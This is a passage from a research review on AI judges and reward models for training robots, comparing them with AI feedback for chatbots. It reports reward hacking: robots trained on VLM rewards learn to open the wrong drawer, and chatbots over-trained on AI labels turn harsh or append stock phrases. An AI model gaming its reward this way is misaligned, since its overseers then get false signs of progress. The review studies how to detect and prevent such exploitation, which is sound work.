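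1. A model based on Qwen3-VL-4B trains on labelled demonstrations of eight tasks. It learns to carry out a requested style and to answer a question about a demonstration, such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high.
2. A frozen copy of the model answers that question for 100 unlabelled demonstrations of a new task.
3. The policy trains on the new demonstrations, with each answer added to the instruction.

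The first two columns of results below show how often a model identified the style correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The last two show how often the simulated robot then did as requested.

| Choice of style | Qwen3-VL-4B without this training | Trained recogniser | Robot trained without labels on the new task | Robot trained with the recogniser's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp low or high | 51% | 100% | 59% | 90% |
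| Release low or high | 46% | 100% | 53% | 81% |
| Narrow or wide detour | 53% | 92% | 57% | 75% |
| Grasp from the side or top | 50% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Place in the centre or corner | 59% | 90% | 67% | 83% |
| Average | 51.8% | 96.4% | 59.4% | 83.8% |

The untrained model performed close to chance, but it received only three camera images. The trained recogniser also received the position and orientation of the robot's hand, which probably made grasp and release heights much easier to judge. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from training.

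Poor labels made the robot worse at following requests. A policy trained on the untrained model's labels followed 60% of requests about placement and 50% of those about grasp height. The rates were 50% and 55% with randomly shuffled labels, and 98% and 96% with correct labels. On a real arm, the full method followed 37 of 40 requests, compared with 21 of 40 without labels. The real tasks included choosing between direct and bank shots at billiards, a choice the robot had first learned in air hockey.

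The preferences are predefined categories, nearly all with two values. In the simulated demonstrations, the arm either took a direct path or made a detour of 20 to 25 centimetres, so no category fits a person who wants a detour of 10 centimetres. The recogniser also cannot output "neither". Its labels do not rank the styles, so the user still has to say which one they want.

*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) learns a scale from gentle to firm, including the values in between. GPT-4o mini picks a point on it from a request such as "a bit more pressure than before", and needs descriptions of only the two ends. In tests on wiping a table and folding a T-shirt, the robot came closer to the requested style than policies that took the request directly with the same two labels. However, another copy of GPT-4o mini wrote the requests. Two copies of one model are likely to use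 "firm" in the same way, but real users may use it differently.

### Learning what a particular person wants

A few projects have tested language models with real users. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that sometimes asks which sauce the user wants or whether its arm is blocking their view. It asks about the choices it is least sure of. A language model summarizes the answers about sauces in a short text and uses it to predict what the person would like with the next food. Fixed rules prevent collisions whatever the user prefers. In an online study, 60 participants significantly preferred the robot's choices to those of a version that did not adapt to them. This is the most direct evidence here that information about a person improves a robot's choices, although the participants did not eat with the robot.

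Shankar and colleagues worked with 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis, for whom answering many questions can be exhausting. The participants watched videos of a robot preparing a meal and gave their opinions in 4 to 226 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned their comments into rules for speed, distance and how often the robot should announce its actions. A rule might set a medium distance by default but a larger one when the robot approaches from the side.

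Giving comments took about six minutes. When the same people compared pairs of settings, they completed about 41 of 153 comparisons within a 30-minute limit and found it much more tiring. A questionnaire took four minutes and was also easy, but someone has to write a new one for each robot and setting. Most participants agreed that the resulting rules suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. However, the participants only reviewed the rules and did not see a robot follow them. The study also did not compare the resulting behaviour with behaviour based on the questionnaire.

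Other studies tested whether a model understands a correction. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 participants typed remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o then changed the list of things the reward measured. It could add the laptop, widen "laptop" to all electronics, or remove an irrelevant bowl. Participants rated the method significantly better at understanding their intent than one method that could only add items and another that could only remove them. But the experimenters had chosen the preference in advance, so the study does not show that the robot learned anyone's own taste.

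*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines remarks with physical corrections. If a driver turns the wheel and says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model estimates which reward weights to change, by how much and with what confidence. A vague "Stay away!" gets low confidence, so the steering counts for more. In simulation, this cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using steering alone or simpler ways of combining the two. A language model can also help choose which questions the robot asks. Merker and colleagues used one to rule out irrelevant features, such as an apple on the table, before choosing targeted comparisons. In simulation, this beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

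The clearest evidence of how much a few preference judgments can add comes from work on text. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons between written answers. In the next 15 comparisons, they preferred an answer tailored to their earlier choices over GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

### How far shared defaults go

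One could argue that most household preferences are shared, so a model can guess them without asking. Almost nobody wants coffee spilled on a laptop, for example. If people split 95–5 on 80 out of 100 pairs of robot behaviors and 60–40 on the other 20, the best single set of labels matches 88% of their choices, which may be good enough for a robot's first day in a home.

Some evidence supports this reply. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes four reasons behind where people put things: what fits the space, what belongs together, where others would expect to find an item, and what the person uses most. The first three should be much the same in many homes, while the last depends on habit. In *FirePlace* (2025), 30 people made 2,075 comparisons of object placements in 3D scenes. When judging common sense, they preferred a method that uses a language model's general knowledge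 over one earlier system 62% of the time and over another 76%. These results show that general knowledge can produce sensible placements, but not that the placements suit each person's habits.

Robots can also infer some preferences from the situation, because almost anyone would share them. Li and colleagues replaced some explicit preferences with hints, such as a remark that a mug has just come out of the microwave, which implies holding it by the handle. After training on a mixture of tasks with and without preferences, π0.5 scored 70% for satisfying preferences on reworded instructions, though some of these instructions still stated the preference.

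A model's default assumptions are least reliable where people's preferences differ. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that its method handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down on personal or counterintuitive ones. A model can also generalise a preference too broadly or too narrowly. *GIFT* (2026) used a language model to apply a user's inferred intent to more than 50 new objects, which worked better than matching objects by appearance or wording, but the model could vary unpredictably in how broadly it described the intent. For example, it might turn "Keep coffee away from my laptop" into a rule about laptops or about everything valuable on the desk.

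In the example with 100 pairs, a default label is wrong for 5% of people on each shared choice and 40% on each divided one, so asking a user about a divided choice helps far more than asking about a shared one. To find the divided choices, researchers need labels from many people, with the disagreements left in. A rare preference can still matter a great deal to the person who has it. Shankar and colleagues cite a comment from someone who felt unsafe when the robot was on their left side. A default based on what most people like would miss this, but the user could correct it with one sentence.

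## How benchmarks can overstate progress

A benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of recordings. A robot in training keeps producing new behaviour and repeats whatever earns a reward, so a model with a good benchmark score can still be a poor teacher. For example, RoboReward-8B ranked first of 22 models in January 2026 on RoboRewardBench, which was built by the same team as the model. In September 2026, its balanced accuracy on FailBench was 0.62, lower than the 0.68 of the general model it was built on.

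### One model on two benchmarks

Navasardyan and colleagues used FailBench to compare each of five specialist detectors with the general model it was fine-tuned from. Both models in each pair received the same prompt and input.

| Specialist | Base model | Specialist's balanced accuracy | Base model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
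| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five specialists scored lower than their base models on FailBench, although Guardian and FailSense practically tied with theirs. RoboReward's drop is surprising because the same fine-tuning had cut its error on RoboRewardBench by about a quarter. The general models also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash came first on FailBench, but its preview version came only 12th on RoboRewardBench.

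This is partly because RoboRewardBench measures the error in a score from 1 to 5, while FailBench measures only whether a success verdict is correct. Scoring a perfect attempt 4 is only one level off but gives the wrong verdict, while scoring a hopeless attempt 3 is two levels off but gives the right one. RoboReward lost its advantage over its base model on 100 clips that FailBench took from RoboRewardBench when the models were judged only on success or failure. Both scored 0.71, with a 5 counted as success and a 2 or 3 as failure.

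Some inputs also differ from the videos RoboReward was trained on, because two FailBench sources supply only start and end frames. Without those two sources, RoboReward's average rises to 0.64 and its base model's to 0.69, so the gap between them hardly changes.

FailBench shows that first place on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model will recognise success on another laboratory's robot, although it does not show that RoboReward gives bad progress scores.

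### Familiar sources and manufactured failures

Lee and colleagues kept the task descriptions in RoboReward's training and test sets separate but drew both sets from the same two collections. The test therefore measures how well the model handles new tasks in largely familiar surroundings.

Guardian's results on FailBench suggest how much familiar data can raise a model's score. Two of the benchmark's sources came from Guardian's designers. On those two, Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 for its base model. On the other eleven, Guardian averaged 0.60 and its base model averaged 0.64.

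The larger gain came on a source whose designers had made the failures by altering or reversing successful recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector can do well on such failures by recognising traces of how they were made. For example, a shortened video may stop while the arm is still moving, but a real failed attempt often continues until time runs out. Of the 67 failures that FailBench took from PhAIL, a set of real bin-picking trials, 61 were timeouts. Guardian's smaller gain came on natural failures, so knowing the source seems to help there too. Similarly, RoboReward's generated failures greatly improved its scores on the whole test set but not on RoboArena's natural failures.

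A lopsided test set can also inflate a failure detector's accuracy. RoboFAC's published accuracy was 80.6% on 960 failures and 244 successes, but a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 79.7%. On a balanced set of 60 FailBench clips, RoboFAC answered "failure" for all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. At those rates, it would score 81.1% on the original test set, close to the published figure.

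### When a model supplies the labels or the final grade

GPT-5 mini helped label RoboReward's data and then ranked second on its benchmark, well ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B. On the RoboArena episodes, which people scored, it ranked fifth, slightly behind Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5 mini may have benefited from labels it helped make, although RoboArena also differs from the other episodes in its robot and tasks.

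Some studies use a VLM to judge whether the finished robot works. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* used InternVL 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 to judge a robot policy in generated videos, and the combined success rates ranged from 17% to 36% depending on the video model. Adding a second VLM can offset some of the first one's mistakes, but not mistakes that both make.

Checking a grader on one source is not enough, because its accuracy can be lower on others. Navasardyan and colleagues cite WorldGym, which tests robots in generated video. WorldGym used GPT-4o to grade its generated videos after measuring the model's balanced accuracy at 0.89 on recordings of one robot system. Across FailBench's sources, GPT-4o averaged 0.69.

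Benchmarks are most likely to overstate progress when the same VLM supplies the training rewards and evaluates the results. In a nut-fitting experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, true success stayed at zero across five training runs while Qwen3-VL's rewards rose. They caught the failure because the simulator also recorded true success. If they had used Qwen3-VL for the final evaluation too, the experiment would have looked successful.

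### Scripts described as people

*REBEL* (2023) is about robots learning from human feedback, but a scripted teacher provided that feedback. A reader of the title alone could easily assume that people taught the robots, and PrefVLM's wording gives a similar impression.

Replacing a scripted teacher with people can change which learning method looks best. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested several methods with both kinds of teacher. Two performed about the same with both, but a third did far worse with the scripted teacher than with people.

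Label savings measured with scripted labels may also shrink when people do the labeling. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones. At the lower end, a method that needs 1,000 scripted labels would need about 2,000 human ones. Their human labelers were also partly a convenience sample, because one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight simulated robot tasks.

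### Comparing with a robot that a person taught

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that more accurate models can train better robots. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to score progress on three simulated tasks and saved copies at several stages of training. They measured each copy's error on new simulator recordings, then trained robots with each copy and with the original model. The correlation between a copy's accuracy and the robot's performance was 0.83.

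In a straight-line fit, a correlation of 0.83 means that accuracy accounts for about 69% (0.83²) of the variation in performance. But the copies ranged from untrained to fully trained, and every test used the simulator they had learned in. The result supports choosing a much more accurate teacher over a much less accurate one, but it doesn't show that RoboReward's lead of 0.026 over GPT-5 mini would make any difference to a robot's performance.

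The second experiment used a real WidowX arm and, unusually, included policies trained with rewards from a person. The arm had to move a toy monkey onto a towel or pull out a drawer, in settings absent from RoboReward's training data. The teacher scored each attempt once, at the end. The human teacher gave a 1 for success and a 0 for failure, while the model teachers gave scores from 1 to 5. Each policy trained for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt.

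| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward delivered 64% of the improvement that a person's rewards did on the monkey task (45 points versus 70) and 88% on the drawer task (70 versus 80). Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so its standard error can be as high as 11 points. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is probably real, but its 10-point shortfall against human rewards on the drawer task could easily be chance, and its 25-point shortfall on the monkey task is only 1.7 standard errors of the difference. These calculations also leave out variation between training runs.

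The order of the two models matches their order on RoboRewardBench, but with only two models that would happen half the time by chance. Gumbsch and colleagues found the opposite order. In their tests, robots trained with RoboReward solved none of four Meta-World tasks, while robots trained on plain success verdicts from Qwen3-VL-8B solved some of them. RoboReward had learned from real video rather than simulation, which may partly explain the reversal. Gumbsch and colleagues also converted its scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so a failed attempt with a middling score still earned half the full reward.

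Many studies compare an AI teacher only with other automatic methods. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that robots succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often with Robometer as with the best baseline. A ratio like this does not show how well a person would have taught the robot. On the monkey task, for example, RoboReward did five times as well as Gemini but a third worse than the person.

### Tasks that the last picture settles

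Benchmarks can overstate progress when success is easy to recognise in the final frame, as it usually is when the task is to open a drawer or put a toy on a towel. A teacher can do well on such tasks without detecting what the arm hit on the way. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to short tasks. Tasks with several stages, or with damage that is no longer visible at the end, would be a harder test.

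Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made mistakes even on these simple tasks. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer shut, but only 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the shut-drawer video, its description included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, although the robot had never secured the handle. They note that RoboReward sometimes gives false rewards too.

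### What a 77% judge does to a robot that mostly fails

Real robots often start with success rates as low as the 5% and 10% in this experiment. Suppose a robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and a judge accepts 90% of successes and 36% of failures. The judge's balanced accuracy is (90% + 64%) / 2, or 77%, the same as the best score on FailBench. It accepts 90 successes and 324 failures, so the measured success rate is 41% rather than the true 10%, and 78% of the attempts it rewards are failures.

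In general, if s is the true success rate,

reported success = 0.90·s + 0.36·(1 − s) = 0.36 + 0.54·s

| True success | Reported success | Failures among rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 98% |
| 10% | 41% | 78% |
| 50% | 63% | 29% |
| 80% | 79% | 9% |

The judge looks far better on a benchmark with equal numbers of successes and failures (the third row) than it does early in training. It also understates improvement. If the robot's true success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the rate the judge reports rises only from 41% to 47%.

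Another judge could have the same balanced accuracy and be much more useful. If it accepted 59% of successes and 5% of failures, it would reward 59 successes and 45 failures. Failures would then make up 43% of rewarded attempts rather than 78%. A benchmark should therefore report false-positive and false-negative rates separately.

### How training finds the false positives

If the judge's mistakes were spread evenly over all failures, the robot could still learn. Successes would receive an average reward of 0.90 and failures 0.36, so succeeding more often would always raise the robot's average reward.

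Judges tend to make more mistakes on some kinds of failure than on others. Suppose this one accepts 80% of attempts in which the robot lifts a nut but never fits it onto the peg. A robot that always lifts the nut and stops there earns an average reward of 0.80. The judge accepts 90% of successes and 36% of failures overall, so a robot that attempts the whole task and succeeds half the time earns 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.63. Training therefore favours the robot that never finishes. As that behaviour spreads, the judge's false positive rate climbs from 36% towards 80%, although the judge has not changed. A benchmark cannot measure this in advance, because the failed attempts it contains come from other robots.

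*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards and also found that final scores fell further when failures were rewarded than when successes went unrewarded. In tasks where true rewards were rare, VLM rewards with no correction for noise did worse than intrinsic rewards, which an agent generates for itself, typically for exploring.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot can exploit a reward model while its success rate is rising. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. At first, it opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and failed by opening the upper one further in 14%. The researchers then trained copies of the arm's policy with different rewards and tested them from 512 starting points.

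| Source of the reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true outcome | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |

The small rise in wrong-drawer failures in the first row could be due to chance. The other two rises are well outside the margin of error. A researcher who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that all three rewards were working.

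Some attempts counted as successes even though the robot opened both drawers. If we leave those attempts out, the published figures imply that success rose by about 5 points with Robometer and about 10 with the true outcome.

Robometer's accuracy did not reveal the problem in advance either. On the untrained robot's attempts, it ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was an attempt on the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that had made no progress, which are easy to recognise.

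Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises a policy for straying from its original behaviour. In simplified form, with every attempt given the average score for its outcome, it is

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(average score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The example below uses a β of 0.5, chosen to make the total change about the right size.

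| Outcome | Share before training | Average Robometer score | Calculated share after | Measured share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer open | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer open | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

A reward model can rank success above failure and still reinforce the failure during training. Robometer scored attempts on the wrong drawer slightly below attempts on the right one, but both scored far above the average attempt's 0.32, so training made both more common.

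If training optimizes the reward more strongly, the highest-scoring behaviour comes to dominate. In a version where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, one training method concentrated on the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and the success rate fell in both runs.

The problem also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulator-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% with Robometer and to 10% with the true outcome. Success rose from 11% to 18% with Robometer and to 20% with the true outcome. They had chosen tasks with a tempting wrong object in view, so the results do not show how often such failures would happen in an ordinary kitchen.

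### Testing for exploitation before training

Some researchers now test for exploitation separately from accuracy on recordings. *SOLE-R1* (2026), for example, compares its reward model with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on how easily a robot in training can exploit each one. Luo and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs no training:

1. Run the untrained robot a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. On a real robot, a person can do this from the videos.
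3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The comparison in step 4 depends on the task. With the drawers, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but picked its cube by position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. The researchers predicted that Robometer would encourage this mistake in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

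A program repaired the reward in simulation. After each attempt, it put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, redrew the images and had Robometer score those instead, so an attempt that opened the wrong drawer looked as if nothing had happened. In the arrangement that had gone wrong, this eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful robots also nudged the other drawers.

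The repair needs a simulator during training, although the repaired drawer policies also worked on the real arm. The check works only if someone names the failure in advance. If a robot finds a false positive that nobody labeled, probably only an independent measure of what it did will reveal it, such as a person watching a sample of attempts throughout training.

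## What carries over from AI feedback in language models

Chatbot developers began replacing human labellers with AI models in 2022, slightly before robotics researchers did. They have since compared AI labels directly with human ones, and they found early on that AI judges can be biased and that chatbots can exploit the rewards. Some of what they learned applies to robots, but a chatbot's answer is much easier to produce and judge than a robot's movement.

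### How chatbots came to learn from AI labels

The loop that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots also works for text, with pairs of answers instead of pairs of clips. When people are the teachers, this loop is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave part of the labelling to a language model:

1. A chatbot that has already learned to be helpful from human feedback answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies.
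2. The chatbot writes a critique of its answer based on a written principle, then a revised answer. This happens four times, each time with a principle picked at random from a list of 16, the "constitution".
3. A fresh model trains on the revised answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the less harmful one according to a random principle.
5. A reward model trains on those choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot on the resulting reward.

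People therefore still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, while AI supplied 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the finished chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the test favoured the AI labels, because crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an equally harmless evasion, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

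Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained copies of a small language model on either human labels or labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. Training on AI labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People then judged the results against a baseline model trained without reinforcement learning.

| What people judged | AI labels | Human labels |
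|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared summaries from the two trained models, they chose each half the time. PaLM 2 L's labels had matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with each other on an estimated 73% to 77%. However, the researchers tested PaLM 2 L only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which probably made agreement easier.

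### From preference labels to checklists

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback spread from preference labels to the evaluation of finished models, and then to rubrics (written lists of criteria). Meta's *reWordBench* experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct both to paraphrase training data and to judge the finished chatbots.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a rubric for each request and another to compare two answers against it. Both earned a reward when the verdict matched a known preference. A chatbot trained with this judge averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction-following and general quality, up from 46.8 before training. Training with another AI judge raised the average to 52.3.

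Human labels still have a role. A statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats AI preferences as a possibly biased substitute for human ones and describes work on combining many AI labels with a few good human labels. Simply mixing the two kinds of label may not help. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues added AI labels to human ones, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

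### Order and wording

Text judges can be far more sensitive to order than the robot-video judges in R2S-Eval were. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested RRM-7B, a reward model that reasons before choosing, on an instruction-following benchmark. Its accuracy was 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% with every pair reversed. Leaving aside random variation, the verdict must have depended on position for at least 46% of pairs. In random order, accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing, so a benchmark with a fixed order could have made a useless judge look good. The researchers' own judge, trained on shuffled pairs, varied by only one point.

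Position bias can run in opposite directions within one family of models. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that when the two options in a pair were swapped, PaLM 2 L still picked the same position on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest PaLM 2 did so on 56%, nearly always the second. Asking in both orders is therefore a sensible precaution with robots too, but a correction based on one model's bias could make another model's bias worse.

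*reWordBench* tested text reward models with 28 kinds of change to their input, including typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrases. In its maths questions, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had relied partly on the format. Models that judge robot videos can make a similar mistake if they identify manufactured failures from signs of editing.

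The remedy in *reWordBench* was to penalise a reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − true score)² + 10 · (score − score of the paraphrase)²

If the true score is 4 and the model gives the original a 4 and the paraphrase a 3, the loss is 0 + 10, even though the original score is correct. Training only on paraphrases also made the model more resistant to typos and other changes. On difficult chat questions, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the altered versions but fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the originals.

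It is less clear how to apply this to robots. The researchers paraphrased the answers because paraphrasing the questions had worked less well in early tests. A robot's "answer" is its movement, so the closest equivalent may be the same attempt filmed from another angle. Rewording the robot's instruction corresponds to paraphrasing the question. Researchers would need to test both.

### Scores, reasoning and model size

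A text judge's most likely answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a judge gives answer A a score of 4 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, and answer B a score of 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. This probably carries over to robot rewards, since Robometer already averages over its ten progress bins, and TOPReward got good results from a probability instead of a written number.

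Advice about whether the judge should reason before answering is harder to transfer. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used average scores, asking the judge to explain itself first lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 cases, apparently because the explanation committed it to one answer. On most of the tasks RL-VLM-F checked, however, robots learned better when the VLM analysed the images before choosing. These results may not conflict, because the text result concerned scores and the robot result concerned preferences. Even so, a robotics team should test prompts with and without reasoning.

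Agreement with people rose with model size in the PaLM family, from 62.7% for the smallest model to 73.8% and then 78.0% for the largest. The pattern is less regular with robots; for example, GPT-5 mini had a lower error than GPT-5 on RoboRewardBench.

### Chatbots that exploit the judge

Chatbots also learn faults that a flawed judge rewards. When Bai and colleagues trained theirs for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that training on either human or AI labels led to summaries ending in stray full stops or spaces, which they then removed with a program. These faults are easy to notice and fix, unlike a robot learning to open the wrong drawer.

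Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting some principles and using a random one for each label. They also limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because after step-by-step reasoning it gave one answer a probability close to 100%. This limit produced less extreme behaviour. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 99% corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, while 60% corresponds to only 0.41.

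Many robot methods turn a VLM's choice into a 0 or 1, so softer labels would be easy to try, but they would not correct a VLM that consistently chooses the wrong behaviour.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model judging text sees the whole answer, as the user does, though it may still miss a false claim. A vision-language model judging a robot has only a partial record of a physical event, since the camera angle can hide some of what happened. AI labels work about as well as human labels for summaries, but this is weak evidence that they will work as well on tasks where the judge can't see what it needs to.

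Producing bad examples is also much harder with robots. Bai and colleagues started with 42,496 harmful prompts written by people and had a language model write another 140,335, but producing bad attempts at a robot task usually requires time on a real robot.

AI labels save a smaller share of the total cost when the behavior being labeled is expensive to produce, as it can be with physical robots. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Suppose a human label costs $1 and an AI label costs 10 cents. If producing two texts costs almost nothing, AI labels cut the total by about 90%. If producing two robot attempts costs $10, the total falls from $11 to $10.10, or about 8%. The saving is larger in simulation or when researchers reuse old recordings.

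Robots do have one advantage, because sensors can often check the outcome of a household task, whereas nobody can measure whether a poem is good. A switch can show that a drawer is open, and a scale can show how much water reached the glass. The 2026 review calls the equivalent for language models reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an external check replaces a preference. Tian and colleagues suggest writing such checks in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measurements change over time. A rule might require the gripping force to stay below a limit until the cup is on the plate. Someone still has to install the sensors, though, and sensors can't settle questions of taste.

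Two well-known biases of text judges have no obvious counterpart in robots. The first is a preference for longer answers. The trained models' summaries averaged over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline's, and adjusting for length removed more than half of their lead. A longer video does not make a robot look more thorough in the same way, although a reward summed over every step can favour slow attempts. The second is self-preference, where a judge favours text that it wrote or might have written. A VLM normally does not help produce the robot's movements, but the bias could reappear when one VLM both controls the robot and judges it.

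### Whether written principles help a robot judge

Written criteria can make a language model judge text more accurately without further training. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rubrics written by GPT-4.1-Mini, and its average accuracy on ten sets of comparisons rose from 64.9% to 71.3%. Nearly half of the gain came from one test of precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 10 points. Criteria seem most useful when the judge has to check definite requirements.

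Robot videos have given a less encouraging result, since descriptions of common failures barely improved GPT-5's ordering of rollouts.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, report better results, but on a different task. Their model decides whether an instruction is undesirable before the robot acts on it. The Google DeepMind team generated rules for this from pictures:

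1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a VLM, receives a photo of an ordinary home or office and proposes a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. Gemini writes several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Cutting up a table with the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.
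4. A program combines the rules into a constitution, leaving out those that overlap or conflict.

A language model can then revise a rule by inventing a case where following it would be wrong. "Never injure a person" would rule out surgery, for example. These revisions raised one constitution's agreement with human labels from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or with none.

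The result supports using a constitution to screen instructions, but does not show that it would help judge a rollout. The benchmark, ASIMOV, uses text and still images, and the researchers note that a model can often classify the automatically generated instructions without the picture. A rule against pointing knives at people helps a model reject an instruction to do so, but does not help it see which way a knife is pointing during a rollout.

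A follow-up from the same company, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), found that leading models tended to score lower on safety questions involving images, video or actions than on text questions. According to *ARC* (2026), Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

Written criteria may still help with videos if they describe something visible and someone checks them against recordings. Gumbsch and colleagues' rewritten instructions met both conditions and greatly reduced false positives. Tian and colleagues took their descriptions from evaluators' comments and did not search for the wording that worked best. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so a fair test would give one VLM both kinds of text on the same rollouts.

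### Would robots also learn equally well from AI labels?

In the summary experiment, AI labels worked as well as human labels, even though they produced a less accurate reward model. That model matched human preferences on 74.2% of new pairs, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on human labels. In another test, the more accurate reward model produced the worse chatbot. The warning against choosing a teacher by its accuracy on recordings therefore applies to language models as well as robots.

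The finding that AI and human labels give equal results in language models needs fresh evidence before it can be applied to robots. The closest equivalent is the WidowX experiment by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, which compared rewards given by a person with rewards given by RoboReward, but it measured task success rather than which robot people preferred.

An experiment closer to the chatbot studies would train two copies of a robot policy on the same pairs of rollouts, one with a VLM's labels and one with people's. Other people would then compare the two trained policies without knowing which was which. About 400 independent comparisons would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but researchers would also need to repeat the training to rule out a lucky run.
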